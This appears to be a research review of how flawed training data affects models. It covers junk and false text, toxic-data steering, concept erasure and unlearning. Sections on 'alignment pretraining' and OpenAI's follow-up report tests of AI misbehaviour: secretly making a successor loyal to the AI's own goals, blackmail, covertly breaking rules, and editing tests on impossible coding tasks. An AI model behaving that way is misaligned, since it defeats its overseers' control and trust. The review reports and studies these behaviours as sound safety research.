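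Suppose a model is a single matrix trained to copy its input. Useful text has inputs (1, 0) or (−1, 0), and junk has inputs (0, 1) or (0, −1). A rank-2 matrix can copy both numbers without error, but a rank-1 matrix can copy only one. If 60% of the corpus is junk, copying only the first number gives an average squared error of 0.6, and copying only the second gives 0.4. Training a rank-1 matrix therefore leads it to copy the second number, and the model gets all the useful text wrong. The developer can fix this by removing the junk, or by keeping it and raising the rank to 2.

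In general, the lowest error that a matrix of rank r can reach is

unavoidable noise + σ²ᵣ₊₁ + σ²ᵣ₊₂ + …

where the σ² terms measure how much each pattern contributes to the data, from largest to smallest. In the example they are 0.6 and 0.4. Once the rank is at least the number of patterns, nothing remains but noise, and the junk costs nothing.

The shuffled pages provided a check on this explanation. A model can treat shuffled text separately only after it has seen enough words to recognise it. It has seen none when it predicts the first token of a document, and the model trained with shuffled pages lost its advantage on that token.

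The theorem explains why junk might be harmless to a large model, but not why it would help. It also doesn't account for the shortage of data that made the unfiltered text valuable. The benefit presumably comes from useful content in the discarded pages, which a model with enough capacity can learn without confusing it with the rest.

### The amount of computing this would take

The training needed for unfiltered text to overtake RefinedWeb grows much faster than the corpus. A model with a billion parameters needed about one pass through a 670-million-token sample, three through a 2-billion-token sample and ten through a 10-billion-token sample, so a corpus 15 times as large took about 150 times as much training. Larger models needed fewer passes, while for a model with 80 million parameters, unfiltered text never overtook RefinedWeb on the largest sample.

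By extrapolating to all 240 trillion tokens, Mohri and colleagues estimate that models trained on unfiltered text would overtake those trained on RefinedWeb at around 10^30 arithmetic operations. They got similar figures whether they assumed four passes through the text or 600 training tokens per parameter. This agreement is less reassuring than it looks because the two estimates imply very different model sizes. Training takes about 6 × parameters × tokens operations, so the first implies about 170 trillion parameters and the second about 17 trillion. Both also extend a trend to a corpus 24,000 times larger than the largest sample.

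Current models are far below that budget. Kaplan (2026) reports in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 used less than 10^26 operations, under a ten-thousandth of the estimate. Mohri and colleagues cite a forecast that the largest training runs will reach 10^29 operations by 2030, which would still be only a tenth of the estimate.

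Most developers are not short of filtered text. RefinedWeb's rules would keep about 31 trillion tokens of the full collection, more than the 18 trillion on which Marin's largest model trained. At this scale, the practical lesson is to loosen filters as the available computing grows. Goyal and colleagues (2024), whose work on captioned images Mohri and colleagues cite, had already argued that the right threshold depends on how much computing is available.

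### False statements are a different matter

Capacity helps only when something in the text distinguishes the good from the bad. Suppose that 90% of the sentences beginning "The capital of France is" continue with "Paris" and 10% with "Copenhagen", and nothing earlier on the page indicates which kind it is. The model with the lowest loss gives "Copenhagen" a probability of 10%, however many parameters it has. Mohri and colleagues expect text of this sort to do harm, and they derive when a filter would help. If a share p of the relevant training examples is correct, and a filter keeps a share t of the correct ones and f of the false ones, the correct share becomes

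p × t / (p × t + (1 − p) × f)

If 80% of the examples are correct, a filter that keeps half of the correct ones and a tenth of the false ones raises that share to 95%. But a strict quality filter that favors confident, polished prose might keep 1% of the correct examples and 2% of the false ones, which would lower the share to 67%. Filtering improves accuracy only if it keeps a larger fraction of the correct examples than of the false ones, and few quality filters select for truth.

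To find out how common false text is, the researchers searched Common Crawl for pages related to exam questions in four subjects and had GPT-5 mini judge whether each page supported the correct answer. In medical genetics, an average of 2.8 pages per question supported it and 0.23 contradicted it. In world religions, the averages were 5.89 and zero. These results are reassuring for textbook facts, but people spread few rumours about subjects like genetics. The researchers did not check topics such as vaccines or a politician's record, where the ratio could be far worse.

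They did not measure bias either. They measured loss, and a model can lower its loss by learning a stereotype that also appears in the test text. A model that fits ordinary web text better may therefore reproduce its prejudices more closely.

The study also doesn't show that developers can stop deduplicating. A page with 1,000 copies in the full collection would have, on average, 0.04 copies in a 10-billion-token sample, so the experiments included hardly any of the repetition in a real run on unfiltered text. For the same reason, leaked test questions were probably too rare to matter. The crawl predates 2023 and has little AI-generated text, and all the models used one standard design and had no post-training.

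### Toxic text that makes a model easier to correct

Post-training matters a lot when the flaw is toxic language. *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* (2023) found that removing toxic pages made a model produce less toxic text but also made it worse at recognising toxicity. In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* (2025), Li, Chen and colleagues asked whether a model that recognises toxicity better is also easier to correct.

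They reason that a model encodes many more features than its representation has dimensions, so the features' directions can't all be at right angles to each other. If the direction for toxicity has a cosine similarity of 0.8 with the direction for a harmless feature such as informal speech, moving a representation one unit away from toxicity also moves it 0.8 units away from informality. A developer who suppresses toxicity in this model also damages its casual writing.

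In a toy experiment, the researchers trained small transformers to represent 12 features in four dimensions. With the best possible arrangement, each feature would have an overlap of about 0.43 with its nearest neighbour. In practice the overlap was around 0.8, and higher for features that were rare in the training data. Adding examples of a rare feature brought its overlap down to the level of the others. If toxicity behaves the same way, a model trained on a corpus with very little toxic text should learn a representation of toxicity that is hard to separate from everything else.

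They then trained language models with about a billion parameters on a fixed amount of C4 (some 20 billion tokens) plus posts from 4chan, an anonymous forum known for abuse. They varied the share of 4chan posts from 0% to 25% and trained each version twice. To test the representations, they fitted a linear classifier to the output of each attention head and measured how well it detected toxic sentences. Raising the share of 4chan posts from 0% to 25% increased the average accuracy by only about one percentage point. The gain was larger among the most accurate heads, which matter most for the correction method.

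That method, called steering, shifts the outputs of the 30 most informative heads away from the toxic direction as the model generates text, without changing the weights. The table compares steering with other corrections in models trained on data with no 4chan posts ("clean") and on data with 10% 4chan posts. Perspective API scores toxicity from 0 to 100 on the models' continuations of prompts from two test sets, ToxiGen and RealToxicityPrompts.

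| Correction | ToxiGen, clean | ToxiGen, 10% | RealToxicityPrompts, clean | RealToxicityPrompts, 10% | Loss, clean | Loss, 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 | 31.2 | 46.1 | 2.60 | 2.62 |
| Instruction in the prompt | 32.1 | 29.1 | 31.0 | 24.8 | 2.62 | 2.62 |
| Instruction tuning | 39.3 | 37.6 | 28.0 | 25.8 | 2.68 | 2.71 |
| Preference training | 38.9 | 27.5 | 29.7 | 13.0 | 2.71 | 2.73 |
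| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 | 24.8 | 20.1 | 2.63 | 2.65 |
| Medium steering | 28.3 | 8.2 | 20.4 | 14.3 | 2.72 | 2.85 |
| Strong steering | 19.8 | 2.6 | 13.3 | 7.1 | 2.88 | 3.23 |

Without correction, the model trained partly on 4chan posts was clearly more toxic than the clean model, but with any of the corrections it was less toxic than the clean model. The toxicity of steered models fell as the share of 4chan posts rose to 10% and increased beyond that, though it stayed below the clean model's.

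Comparing the two models at the same steering strength is somewhat misleading, because medium and strong steering did more damage to the one trained on 4chan. Under strong steering, its loss rose by 0.61, compared with 0.28 for the clean model. A fairer comparison is between the 4chan model under medium steering and the clean model under strong steering, which both had a loss of just under 2.9. At those settings, the 4chan model was much less toxic on ToxiGen (8.2 against 19.8) but slightly more toxic on RealToxicityPrompts (14.3 against 13.3).

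The extra damage also fits poorly with the geometric explanation, since a less entangled direction should be safer to suppress. The explanation could still be right, because the same nominal strength may produce a larger shift in one model than in the other. But Li and colleagues measured overlap directly only in the toy transformers, so the mechanism in the language models is still a guess.

The results after preference training are better evidence that the toxic data helped. The two models had almost the same loss, and the 4chan model was much less toxic on both tests. A further test, an attack in which an algorithm searched for prompts that provoke harmful answers, gives weaker evidence. With strong steering, the attack succeeded on 46% of 200 prompts for the clean model and 38.5% for the 4chan model, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

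4chan differs from C4 in slang, post length and subject, among other things, as well as in toxicity. The models may have learned to recognise and avoid the forum's style, which would lower toxicity scores without teaching them to recognise abusive text in general. Adding a varied mixture of toxic and harmless informal text would help to show whether the models learned about style or about abuse. The result is a good reason not to filter out every toxic page, but the 10% figure applies to one small model and one forum.

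### Adding good examples about AI

A developer can also keep the bad text and add more good text than bad. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tried this with text about AI in *Alignment Pretraining*. Much of what people write about AI describes machines that deceive or turn against their makers. A language model trained on this text might learn to predict such behaviour from an AI, and then behave that way when a prompt tells it that it is an AI. The researchers call this self-fulfilling misalignment.

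They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on about 550 billion tokens and changed only the text about AI. For one model, they used a word list to remove documents that mentioned AI laboratories, film villains such as HAL 9000, or robots alongside words such as "kills". This removed 9.3% of the main corpus and 7.9% of the smaller one used in the last stage of pretraining. They made the list broad to miss as little as possible, so it also caught ordinary journalism, such as a report on a public discussion of how the US military should use AI. For another model, they kept everything and added synthetic documents, about 1% of the corpus, in which an AI faces a temptation and behaves well. A third model got a similar amount of text about AIs behaving badly.

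The test had 4,174 questions, each with a good and a bad option. In one question, an AI designing its successor can make the successor loyal to the developers' goals or secretly loyal to the AI's own goals. On the questions that had inspired the synthetic documents, the unfiltered model chose the bad option 45% of the time. Filtering reduced this to 31%, and adding good examples reduced it to 9%. On questions with no matching documents, the figures were 40%, 22% and 6%, so the models had not simply memorised answers. Random guessing would give 50%, so the unfiltered model had only a slight preference for the good options.

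All the models then went through the same instruction tuning and preference training. The next table shows how often (in percent) they chose the bad option on the questions that had inspired the documents, with different instructions before each question.

| Pretraining text | Before post-training | After, no instruction | After, "You are an AI assistant" | After, "helpful, honest, and harmless" |
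|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 44.7 | 34.9 | 41.0 | 33.5 |
| Filtered | 30.9 | 30.8 | 31.4 | 27.7 |
| Unfiltered, good examples added | 9.2 | 13.2 | 12.4 | 9.3 |
| Filtered, good examples added | 4.2 | 15.6 | 10.6 | 7.3 |
| Unfiltered, bad examples added throughout | 50.8 | 26.9 | 26.8 | 20.9 |
| Unfiltered, bad examples added near the end | 67.2 | 44.6 | 46.8 | 42.3 |

The benefit of filtering that remained after post-training depended on the instruction given to the model. With no instruction, the gap between the filtered and unfiltered models shrank from 14 points to 4. But the prompts used before post-training had included a statement that the model was an AI, and with the most similar instruction afterwards, the gap was still almost 10 points. Filtering made little difference only when the corpus also contained the good examples. Adding those examples helped much more than filtering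 did, and that benefit remained under every instruction.

Spreading bad examples throughout pretraining produced a model that behaved better after post-training than the unfiltered one. This resembles the result with 4chan posts, and Tice and colleagues suggest the same explanation, that early exposure makes bad behaviour easier for later training to target. When they added bad examples only in the last 9% of pretraining, the model behaved worse than the unfiltered one. Timing mattered less for good examples. Adding them in the final 1% of training gave a rate of 15.2% after post-training with no instruction, close to the 13.2% from adding them throughout.

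These differences come from one training run per condition. The researchers varied the wording of the questions, which shows how sensitive a finished model is to phrasing but not how much the results would change if training were repeated. The model with good examples throughout also scored lower on ordinary benchmarks, averaging 0.45 compared with 0.49 for the unfiltered model. The good examples did not protect against emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning on something narrow, such as bad medical advice, makes a model behave badly in general.

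### The effect outside multiple-choice questions

OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, from March 2026, describes an attempt to reproduce the effect in a model the size of o4-mini, one of the company's reasoning models. The team further trained a pretrained model on 230,000 of the same synthetic documents, either all good or all bad. They then trained both versions, and a third trained on neither set, to solve math and coding problems, with no safety training.

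On the original multiple-choice questions, the three versions ranked in the expected order, but the differences were smaller. That order did not hold in more realistic conversations, where the version trained on good examples and the one trained on bad examples behaved about equally well on five of seven tests. The version trained on good examples did better on a test of whether the model would resort to blackmail, and the one trained on bad examples did better on a test of concern for people's long-term welfare. Both did at least as well as the version trained on neither. When the models worked as agents, with opportunities to break rules secretly or cheat on impossible coding tasks, their average scores did not differ significantly.

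OpenAI suggests that the documents may have made the subject of AI misbehaviour more prominent in the model, however the stories ended. Later training could then have used that knowledge. The experiment wasn't an exact replication, since it added the documents only at the end of pretraining and omitted safety training. But Tice and colleagues also got good results from adding documents late, so timing is unlikely to be the main reason for the difference, and the kind of test probably matters more.

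The formula for false statements helps explain why. It counts only training examples that resemble the question. Suppose 60 pages make a false claim about a drug and 40 correct it. A filter that keeps 90% of the correct pages and 10% of the false ones raises the correct share from 40% to 86%. Adding 140 correct pages instead raises it to 75%, and adding 320 would match the filter. The developer doesn't have to find any false pages to do this. Adding pages works if they resemble what users will ask. Tice and colleagues wrote about 2,800 good documents for each of 2,671 test questions, so the documents closely resembled the test. A story about an honest AI has much less in common with a long coding task in which an agent can quietly edit the tests.

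Their own attempts with fiction support this. Classic novels rewritten to include a kind AI companion improved the test scores far less than documents about AIs in the situations the questions describe. Good examples are therefore most useful when the developer can say fairly precisely which behaviour to change.

### Flaws that have to come out

Misspellings, boilerplate and garbled word order are probably the safest flaws to leave in a very large model's corpus, because the surrounding text usually distinguishes them from ordinary prose. But when a scanning error such as "vegetative electron microscopy" appears in the middle of a good article, nothing before it indicates a fault, so a larger model may just learn the phrase more reliably.

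Adding data can also correct spurious correlations. If every duck in a corpus is on a pond, more parameters won't teach a model to separate ducks from water, but photographs of ducks on grass will. Likewise, a language with too few pages needs more text.

Neither extra capacity nor good examples will remove memorised content. A thousand harmless pages about banking won't erase an account number that a model learned from a leaked statement, and a larger model has more room to store it. Developers have to remove leaked test questions for the same reason, and heavy duplication makes both problems worse. They also have to remove images of child abuse, whatever the effect on the model.

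Whether to keep toxic text is a harder decision, and it depends on who will control the model. A company that serves the model through its own website can apply preference training or steering before anyone uses it, and may well get a less toxic product by keeping some toxic text in the corpus. If the company publishes the weights instead, users can leave the steering off, and the model would then be more toxic than one trained on clean text.

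## Repairing a representation after training

To repair a representation after training, developers have to find how the model encodes a flaw, then remove it without removing too much else. Most of the methods in this section target an attribute or a cue. Making a model lose a body of knowledge is a different problem, for which developers use unlearning.

### Finding the flaw inside the model

The usual tool is a linear probe, a simple classifier that predicts an attribute from a frozen representation. To test whether a model encodes gender, a researcher runs a few thousand biographies through it and trains logistic regression to predict each person's gender from the model's vectors. If the probe does clearly better than guessing on new biographies, the representation contains gender in a form that a linear classifier can use. The probe's weights also give a direction that the researcher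 can try to remove from the representation.

A probe can find only attributes that somebody has labelled, and it doesn't show whether the model uses them. In *LEACE* (2023), Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues tested whether BERT uses part-of-speech information. They erased it from one layer at a time, using the method the paper introduces, and measured how much worse BERT became at filling in missing words. The damage was greatest at layer 11, although previous work had found that probes detect parts of speech best in earlier layers.

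A sparse autoencoder needs no labels to start with. It is a small network that learns to rebuild each representation h from a long list of directions d₁, d₂ and so on:

h ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + …

Here b is a constant vector, and training pushes almost all f values to zero for any one input. Because so few directions are active at once, many correspond to something a person can recognise, such as legal language. The researcher reads the inputs that activate a direction most strongly and decides what it represents. This can reveal a flaw that nobody had thought to label, but somebody has to look through thousands of directions, and a flaw spread across many of them is easy to miss.

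BiLRP, the method that exposed PubMedCLIP's reliance on written annotations, explains why a model encodes two inputs as similar. It builds on layer-wise relevance propagation, an older technique that works backwards through the network and divides each number in an image's representation among the regions that produced it. BiLRP does this for both images, multiplies the shares from one by the shares from the other, and adds up the products over all the numbers in the representation.

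Suppose the representation is a single number. For scan A it is 4, of which the lungs contribute 1 and a written annotation 3. For scan B it is 5, of which the lungs contribute 2 and the annotation 3. The similarity is 4 × 5 = 20, and it divides up as follows:

| | Lungs in B | Annotation in B |
|---|---|---|
| Lungs in A | 2 | 3 |
| Annotation in A | 6 | 9 |

Only 2 of the 20 come from comparing lungs with lungs. Kauffmann and colleagues needed neither diagnoses nor the source of each scan for this analysis. But a person still has to look at the result and know that annotations are irrelevant to the diagnosis.

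### Subtracting a direction

If a flaw corresponds to a direction v of length 1, the simplest repair subtracts the part of each representation h that lies along v:

h' = h − (h·v)v

With h = (3, 4) and v = (1, 0), the dot product h·v is 3, so h' = (3, 4) − 3 × (1, 0) = (0, 4). The first number in h' is zero for every input, so later parts of the network can't use it.

Removing a feature may not remove the information it carried, because other features may be correlated with it. Suppose each vector encodes a biography. The first number is 3 for women and −3 for men, and the second is 4 if the biography mentions nursing and 0 if it doesn't. If 80% of the women's biographies and 20% of the men's mention nursing, then even without the first number, a classifier can predict "woman" whenever the second is above 2 and "man" otherwise, and be right 80% of the time.

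Bolukbasi and colleagues used this kind of subtraction on word vectors, with a gender direction computed from ten pairs such as "she" and "he". SentDebias, a later method, extends it to sentences. It encodes pairs of sentences that differ only in such words, finds the main directions in which the pairs differ, and subtracts them. The developer has to know the attribute and have word pairs for it, which is easy for gender but much harder for social class.

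### The criticism of debiased word vectors

Gonen and Goldberg (2019), in *Lipstick on a Pig*, showed that real word vectors have the same problem as the nursing example. They took the 500 words that leaned most male and the 500 that leaned most female before debiasing, leaving out explicitly gendered words such as "mother". A clustering algorithm sorted the debiased vectors into two groups, which matched the original lean for 92.5% of the words, compared with 99.9% before debiasing. A classifier trained on 1,000 debiased words predicted the original lean of 4,000 others with 88.9% accuracy.

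This happens because subtracting one direction hardly changes the distances between most words. "Nurse" is still close to "receptionist" and "caregiver", even though it is no longer closer to explicitly female words than to male ones. Gonen and Goldberg argue that these remaining links are the more serious problem in practice. A system that screens job applications could learn from past decisions to mark down applications containing one stereotypically female word, and then mark down those containing similar words, without using "she".

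They got similar results for GN-GloVe, a set of word vectors whose developers had tried during training to confine gender to a single number in each vector, so that users could drop it. The clusters matched the original gender lean for 85.6% of words, and the classifier was right 96.5% of the time. So intervening during training doesn't help if it relies on the same narrow definition of bias.

The clustering test somewhat overstates how much prejudice remains. It uses the words that lean most strongly male or female, and the female ones include "bra" and "breastfeeding", which are related in meaning and would probably cluster in vectors from an unprejudiced corpus too. The results for professions are stronger evidence that prejudice remains. After Bolukbasi's debiasing, the number of male-leaning words near a profession still correlated at 0.61 with the profession's original lean, down from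 0.75.

### Removing more directions

In *Null It Out*, Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020) responded with iterative nullspace projection (INLP). INLP trains a linear classifier to predict gender, projects out the direction the classifier uses, trains another classifier on what is left, and repeats until new classifiers do no better than guessing. In the biography example, the second round would also remove the mentions of nursing, leaving nothing. Real representations have hundreds of dimensions, so the loss is less drastic.

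The researchers ran 35 rounds on a set of word vectors and repeated Gonen and Goldberg's tests. A linear classifier's accuracy at telling male-leaning from female-leaning words fell from 100% to 49.3%, and the two clusters disappeared. Removing ten directions learned from data cut accuracy to 54.4%, while removing ten based on pairs such as "she" and "he" cut it only to 80.7%.

Other parts of the criticism still applied. The kind of classifier that Gonen and Goldberg had used now did no better than chance, but a small neural network still recovered gender with 85% accuracy, so defeating one classifier is little evidence that another will fail. The correlation between a profession's gender lean and that of its neighbours fell only from 0.85 to 0.73. Ravfogel and colleagues point out that this correlation can't reach zero without damaging the vectors, since "chemist" should stay close to other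 scientific words, whatever their original lean.

INLP also removes more than it has to. In *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush*, Haghighatkhah, Fokkens and colleagues (2022) found that a single projection worked about as well against linear classifiers as the 10 to 15 that INLP needed. They chose v as the difference between the average male vector and the average female vector. Similarities between words matched human judgements better after INLP, but removing gender did not cause this improvement, since Haghighatkhah and colleagues got the same one by adding projections along random directions.

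### What LEACE guarantees

Belrose and colleagues prove that a representation gives linear classifiers no useful information about an attribute exactly when every group has the same average vector. The proof uses the fact that a linear classifier's average score for a group equals its score for the group's average vector. With a convex loss, such as the logistic loss used to train most classifiers, replacing each score with its group's average never raises the loss. So if all the groups have the same average vector, a linear classifier can't do better than making the same prediction for everyone.

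LEACE equalises the averages with the smallest possible change to the vectors, measured by mean squared distance. It rescales the data so that they vary equally in every direction, projects out the difference between the groups, and reverses the rescaling. For an attribute with two values, this removes one dimension. Ravfogel and colleagues used 300 classifiers, each of which can remove one dimension, when they applied INLP to BERT's 768-dimensional representation of biographies.

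LEACE guarantees that, on the data used to fit it, no linear classifier can predict the erased attribute with a lower expected convex loss than the best constant prediction. The developer needs to know which attribute to erase and have labels for it.

That guarantee doesn't cover accuracy, which isn't a convex loss. In the biography example, the average vector is (3, 3.2) for women and (−3, 0.8) for men. LEACE removes the direction between them and leaves one number for each biography, proportional to 2 × the first number − 5 × the second:

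| | Share of group | Original vector | Number left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women, nursing mentioned | 80% | (3, 4) | −14 |
| Women, not mentioned | 20% | (3, 0) | 6 |
| Men, nursing mentioned | 20% | (−3, 4) | −26 |
| Men, not mentioned | 80% | (−3, 0) | −6 |

The average is −10 for both women and men, so logistic regression trained on this number learns nothing. But 80% of the women are below −10 and 80% of the men are above it. A decision tree searches for the best cut-off, so it would find −10 and be right 80% of the time, as often as after the simple projection.

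In practice, nonlinear classifiers can recover far more of a removed attribute than linear ones. In *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, He, Li and colleagues (2026) used LEACE to remove attributes of the celebrity faces in CelebA from the representations of four image models, including CLIP. On the data used to fit LEACE, a linear probe had an AUC of exactly 0.5, the same as guessing. On new faces, linear classifiers reached about 0.54 to 0.55, because averages estimated from one sample aren't exactly right for another. Small neural networks reached 0.86 to 0.90. Because a linear probe will always score 0.5 on the fitting data, a developer can't use that test to tell whether the attribute is gone.

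*Shielded Representations* (2023) tries to close this gap by using a neural network as the probe and repeatedly moving each vector to a point where the network can't tell the groups apart. Belrose and colleagues doubt that any general solution exists. In earlier work, methods that hid an attribute from one family of nonlinear classifiers did not hide it well from others, and they conjecture that full protection is intractable without detailed knowledge of how the data was generated.

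### Removing or bypassing parts of a network

Kauffmann and colleagues reduced CLIP's reliance on writing by deleting components instead of directions. In an early layer, they found the feature maps (grids showing where in an image a learned pattern occurs) that responded most to text, and removed them. This repair restored CLIP's accuracy on trucks with an added logo without lowering its accuracy on the original photographs, which was 85.0% before the repair and 85.2% after. The developer has to know that the problem is text, but doesn't need labels for the trucks.

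They also repaired the defect detectors that depended on fine image noise by blurring every input image. On smoother images, the F1 score rose from 0.80 to 0.93 for the pixel-comparing system and from 0.85 to 0.96 for the one built on a pretrained network. Blurring worked because the defects in these products were visible without the finest detail, but it would be a poor choice for finding hairline cracks.

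Chormai and colleagues reduced a classifier's reliance on the watermarks in ImageNet's carton images without labelling the watermarks. Their method divided one layer of the classifier into four subspaces, each chosen to account for a large part of the "carton" score, and highlighted where in an image each was active. A person looking at a few examples could see that one subspace responded to watermarks. Because that subspace also contained some legitimate evidence, the researchers subtracted only the part of its contribution to the score that exceeded its average for cartons. This raised accuracy on test images with added watermarks by 3.6 percentage points, a bit more than half of the drop the watermarks had caused.

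Retraining the last layer on watermarked photographs did slightly better, with a gain of 4.8 points. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) introduced this approach in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, after observing that networks trained on flawed data often learn the useful features alongside the spurious ones. The developer can therefore keep the rest of the network and fit a new last layer on a small dataset in which every combination of class and background is equally common, with as many waterbirds over land as over water. The new layer learns to give the background less weight.

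Retraining the last layer requires knowing the spurious cue and finding or making examples where the cue doesn't match the label. The last layer must also contain better features to use. Hameed, Nanfack and Belilovsky (2024), in *Not Only the Last-Layer Features for Spurious Correlations*, note that networks sometimes discard important attributes before the last layer. They selected features from every layer and report significant improvements for the worst-performing groups on several benchmarks. Even then, if the same feature encodes both a bird and the water behind it, reducing that feature's weight loses some information about the bird.

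### Finding a spurious direction without labels

Fine-tuning can add flaws of its own, such as the emergent misalignment that follows training on bad medical advice or insecure code. A method from May 2026 called GRASP tries to prevent this without anyone having to name the flaw. Gilligan-Lee, Egan and colleagues (2026), in *Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning*, start with an ordinary LoRA run. In the correction to each weight matrix, they find the strongest single pattern, which consists of an input direction v and an output direction u. They then discard the correction, start again from the pretrained weights, and at every step remove that pattern from the gradient g:

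g' = g − ⟨g, uvᵀ⟩ uvᵀ

This applies the same projection formula to changes in the weights, so the model keeps anything it already encoded along that direction, which may have legitimate uses.

The strongest pattern is the flaw only if three conditions hold. The flaw has to push the weights the same way in every example, as a consistently malicious tone might. The task has to be varied enough to spread its effect over many directions, and the flaw's effect has to be much larger than the task's. If a dataset has no such flaw, the strongest pattern may be part of the task, and GRASP would then suppress something useful. Gilligan-Lee and colleagues suggest inspecting the directions first, so a person still has to judge whether to remove them.

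The main test used a coding model with 32 billion parameters. The table gives the share of harmful answers to general questions, excluding incoherent answers. It also gives the share of vulnerable code the model wrote when completing programs, the behavior the fine-tuning was meant to teach. The methods that remove a direction from the model's activations come from an earlier study by Casademunt and colleagues.

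| Method | Needs labels? | Harmful answers | Vulnerable code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | – | 4.0% | 93.9% |
| Activations, principal components | Yes | 0.5% | 84.8% |
| Activations, sparse autoencoder | Yes | 2.4% | 87.3% |
| Gradients, labelled direction, 1 pass | Yes | 0.6% | 78.8% |
| Gradients, labelled direction, 2 passes | Yes | 3.3% | 93.6% |
| GRASP, 3 passes | No | 0.0% | 92.3% |

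With 800 test answers, a result of zero is compatible with a true rate of up to about 0.4%. The sparse autoencoder did worst of the labelled methods after one pass through the data, but this result comes from one model and one flaw, so it isn't much evidence about sparse autoencoders in general.

GRASP worked less well on ordinary human writing. The researchers fine-tuned a small model on financial posts from Reddit, 70% of them right-leaning. The probability of a right-leaning answer on unrelated political topics rose from 0.34 to 0.47 with ordinary fine-tuning and to 0.40 with GRASP. On a scale of 0 to 5, the substance of the model's financial advice fell from 1.69 to 0.77 with ordinary fine-tuning and to 0.99 with GRASP. Because the advice got worse even with GRASP, it would have been better to leave the posts out.

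GRASP can't remove a flaw inherited from pretraining, because it blocks only what fine-tuning adds. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in LLMs via Causality-Aware Post-Training* (Gui and Ji, 2025) addresses inherited associations by changing the input. Another model replaces every event in the fine-tuning examples and test questions with a random letter, so "husbands set the alarm" might become "A = 1". The model then can't use its associations with husbands or alarms. After fine-tuning on only 100 examples, models with about 3 billion parameters outperformed larger ones on tests of causal and logical reasoning. The method suits questions whose answers depend only on their logical structure. It would be useless for a medical question, whose answer depends on what the events are.

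### Lost features and new tasks

The more closely an attribute is tied to the task, the more accuracy falls when the attribute is removed. Ravfogel and colleagues tested this by training a classifier to predict the sentiment of tweets and using INLP to remove information about whether the writer used African American English. When the dialect was equally common in happy and sad tweets, INLP lowered accuracy only from 76% to 75%. When it made up 80% of the happy tweets and 20% of the sad ones, accuracy fell from 84% to 67%. Part of that loss was intended, since the test tweets had the same skew and the classifier could no longer use dialect to predict sentiment. But 67% is well below the 75% that the classifier reached after INLP without any skew, so INLP must have removed some information about sentiment as well.

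Chest X-rays show how this can harm patients. He et al. used LEACE to hide whether an X-ray showed a chest tube, which doctors use to treat a collapsed lung. Among their 19,237 X-rays, 88% of those with a tube also showed a collapsed lung, compared with 11% of those without. A perfect score, which gives 1 to every X-ray with a collapsed lung and 0 to the rest, would therefore average 0.88 with a tube and 0.11 without. LEACE makes the two averages equal. In the simplest case, it does this by lowering the score of every X-ray with a tube by 0.77 relative to the others, so a collapsed lung with a tube gets 0.23 while one without a tube gets 1.

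The real classifier showed the same pattern. Its AUC for collapsed lungs fell from 0.907 to 0.731, and treated cases became harder to detect than untreated ones. The AUC of a small neural network, which can use nonlinear patterns, fell by only 0.02. LEACE also did not hide the tubes well. Among patients with the same diagnosis, a classifier could still detect a tube with an AUC of 0.77, down from 0.87.

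A variant that equalises the averages separately within each diagnosis restored the linear classifier's AUC to 0.865 and hid the tubes about as well as LEACE did. It needs labels for both the diagnosis and the tube, so a developer must refit it for each new task. The variant made little difference for faces, where most pairs of attributes were only weakly related.

Training a new classifier can also undo much of a repair. Researchers have tested both INLP and LEACE on BERT's representation of the biographies used to predict occupations. The gap in the table summarises how much the classifier's true positive rate differs between women and men across 28 occupations.

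| Repair | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Gap before | Gap after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LEACE, same classifier | 79.3% | 77.3% | 0.198 | 0.084 |
| LEACE, classifier refitted | 79.3% | 78.1% | 0.198 | 0.158 |
| INLP, classifier refitted | 80.9% | 75.2% | 0.184 | 0.095 |

Refitting the classifier after LEACE undid about two thirds of the reduction in the gap. More of the reduction remained with INLP, but accuracy fell further. INLP removed many more directions, and in each round Ravfogel and colleagues trained the gender classifier on biographies from a single occupation, which targets the within-occupation differences that the gap measures. The two studies don't show which of these two factors mattered more.

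Further training of the network itself is a harder test, because earlier layers can learn to encode the attribute in a new way. In the insecure-code experiment, blocking a labelled direction worked for one pass through the data, but after a second pass harmful answers rose from 0.6% to 3.3%. Gilligan-Lee and colleagues attribute this to the model learning the same behaviour through other directions. In Steed and colleagues' experiments, the projection method SentDebias made little difference after fine-tuning.

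Deleting CLIP's text-responsive feature maps could help every system built on the repaired model, as long as later training doesn't restore the reliance on text. The exception is a system that has to read street signs, which would probably get worse. Kauffmann and colleagues tested the deletion only on trucks, with the rest of the network frozen.

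## Filtering before training compared with removal afterwards

To compare filtering fairly with post-hoc repair, researchers need two copies of a model, one trained on the full corpus and one on a filtered version. They repair the first copy and compare it with the second. Pretraining twice is expensive, so few teams have done this, and most of those removed a field of knowledge, such as medicine or hazardous biology. Knowledge is fairly easy to measure, because an exam question has a right answer and a model that knows nothing about the subject should score no better than chance. Nobody has an equally clean test for whether a model has lost a stereotype.

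These experiments usually compare filtering with unlearning, which trains a finished model to lose the chosen knowledge. The results are good evidence about how long each kind of removal lasts. Applying them to biases and artefacts is an inference, and it is more reliable for some flaws than for others.

### Hazardous biology

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained language models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on 550 billion tokens. They wanted to keep knowledge related to biological weapons out of the models, and they measured that knowledge with public exam questions as a proxy for dangerous information. They compiled 6,178 technical terms and flagged documents that contained at least two of them. A strong filter deleted every flagged document, which removed 8.4% of the main corpus. A weaker one did the same in the main stage of training, but in the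 short final stage it restored flagged documents that a classifier judged harmless.

Many of the exam questions are easy to guess, and always choosing the longest answer scores 46%. The first column of results therefore leaves out questions that three other models could all answer from the options alone. For the second, the researchers gave the model each question without the options and checked which answer it gave the highest probability. Random guessing scores 25% on both. MMLU is a broad set of exam questions, and the last column averages it with three tests of language and common sense.

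| Filter | Hazardous biology, options shown | Hazardous biology, options hidden | MMLU | General average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 43.0% | 36.3% | 44.9% | 56.1% |
| Strong | 35.4% | 24.4% | 43.2% | 55.5% |
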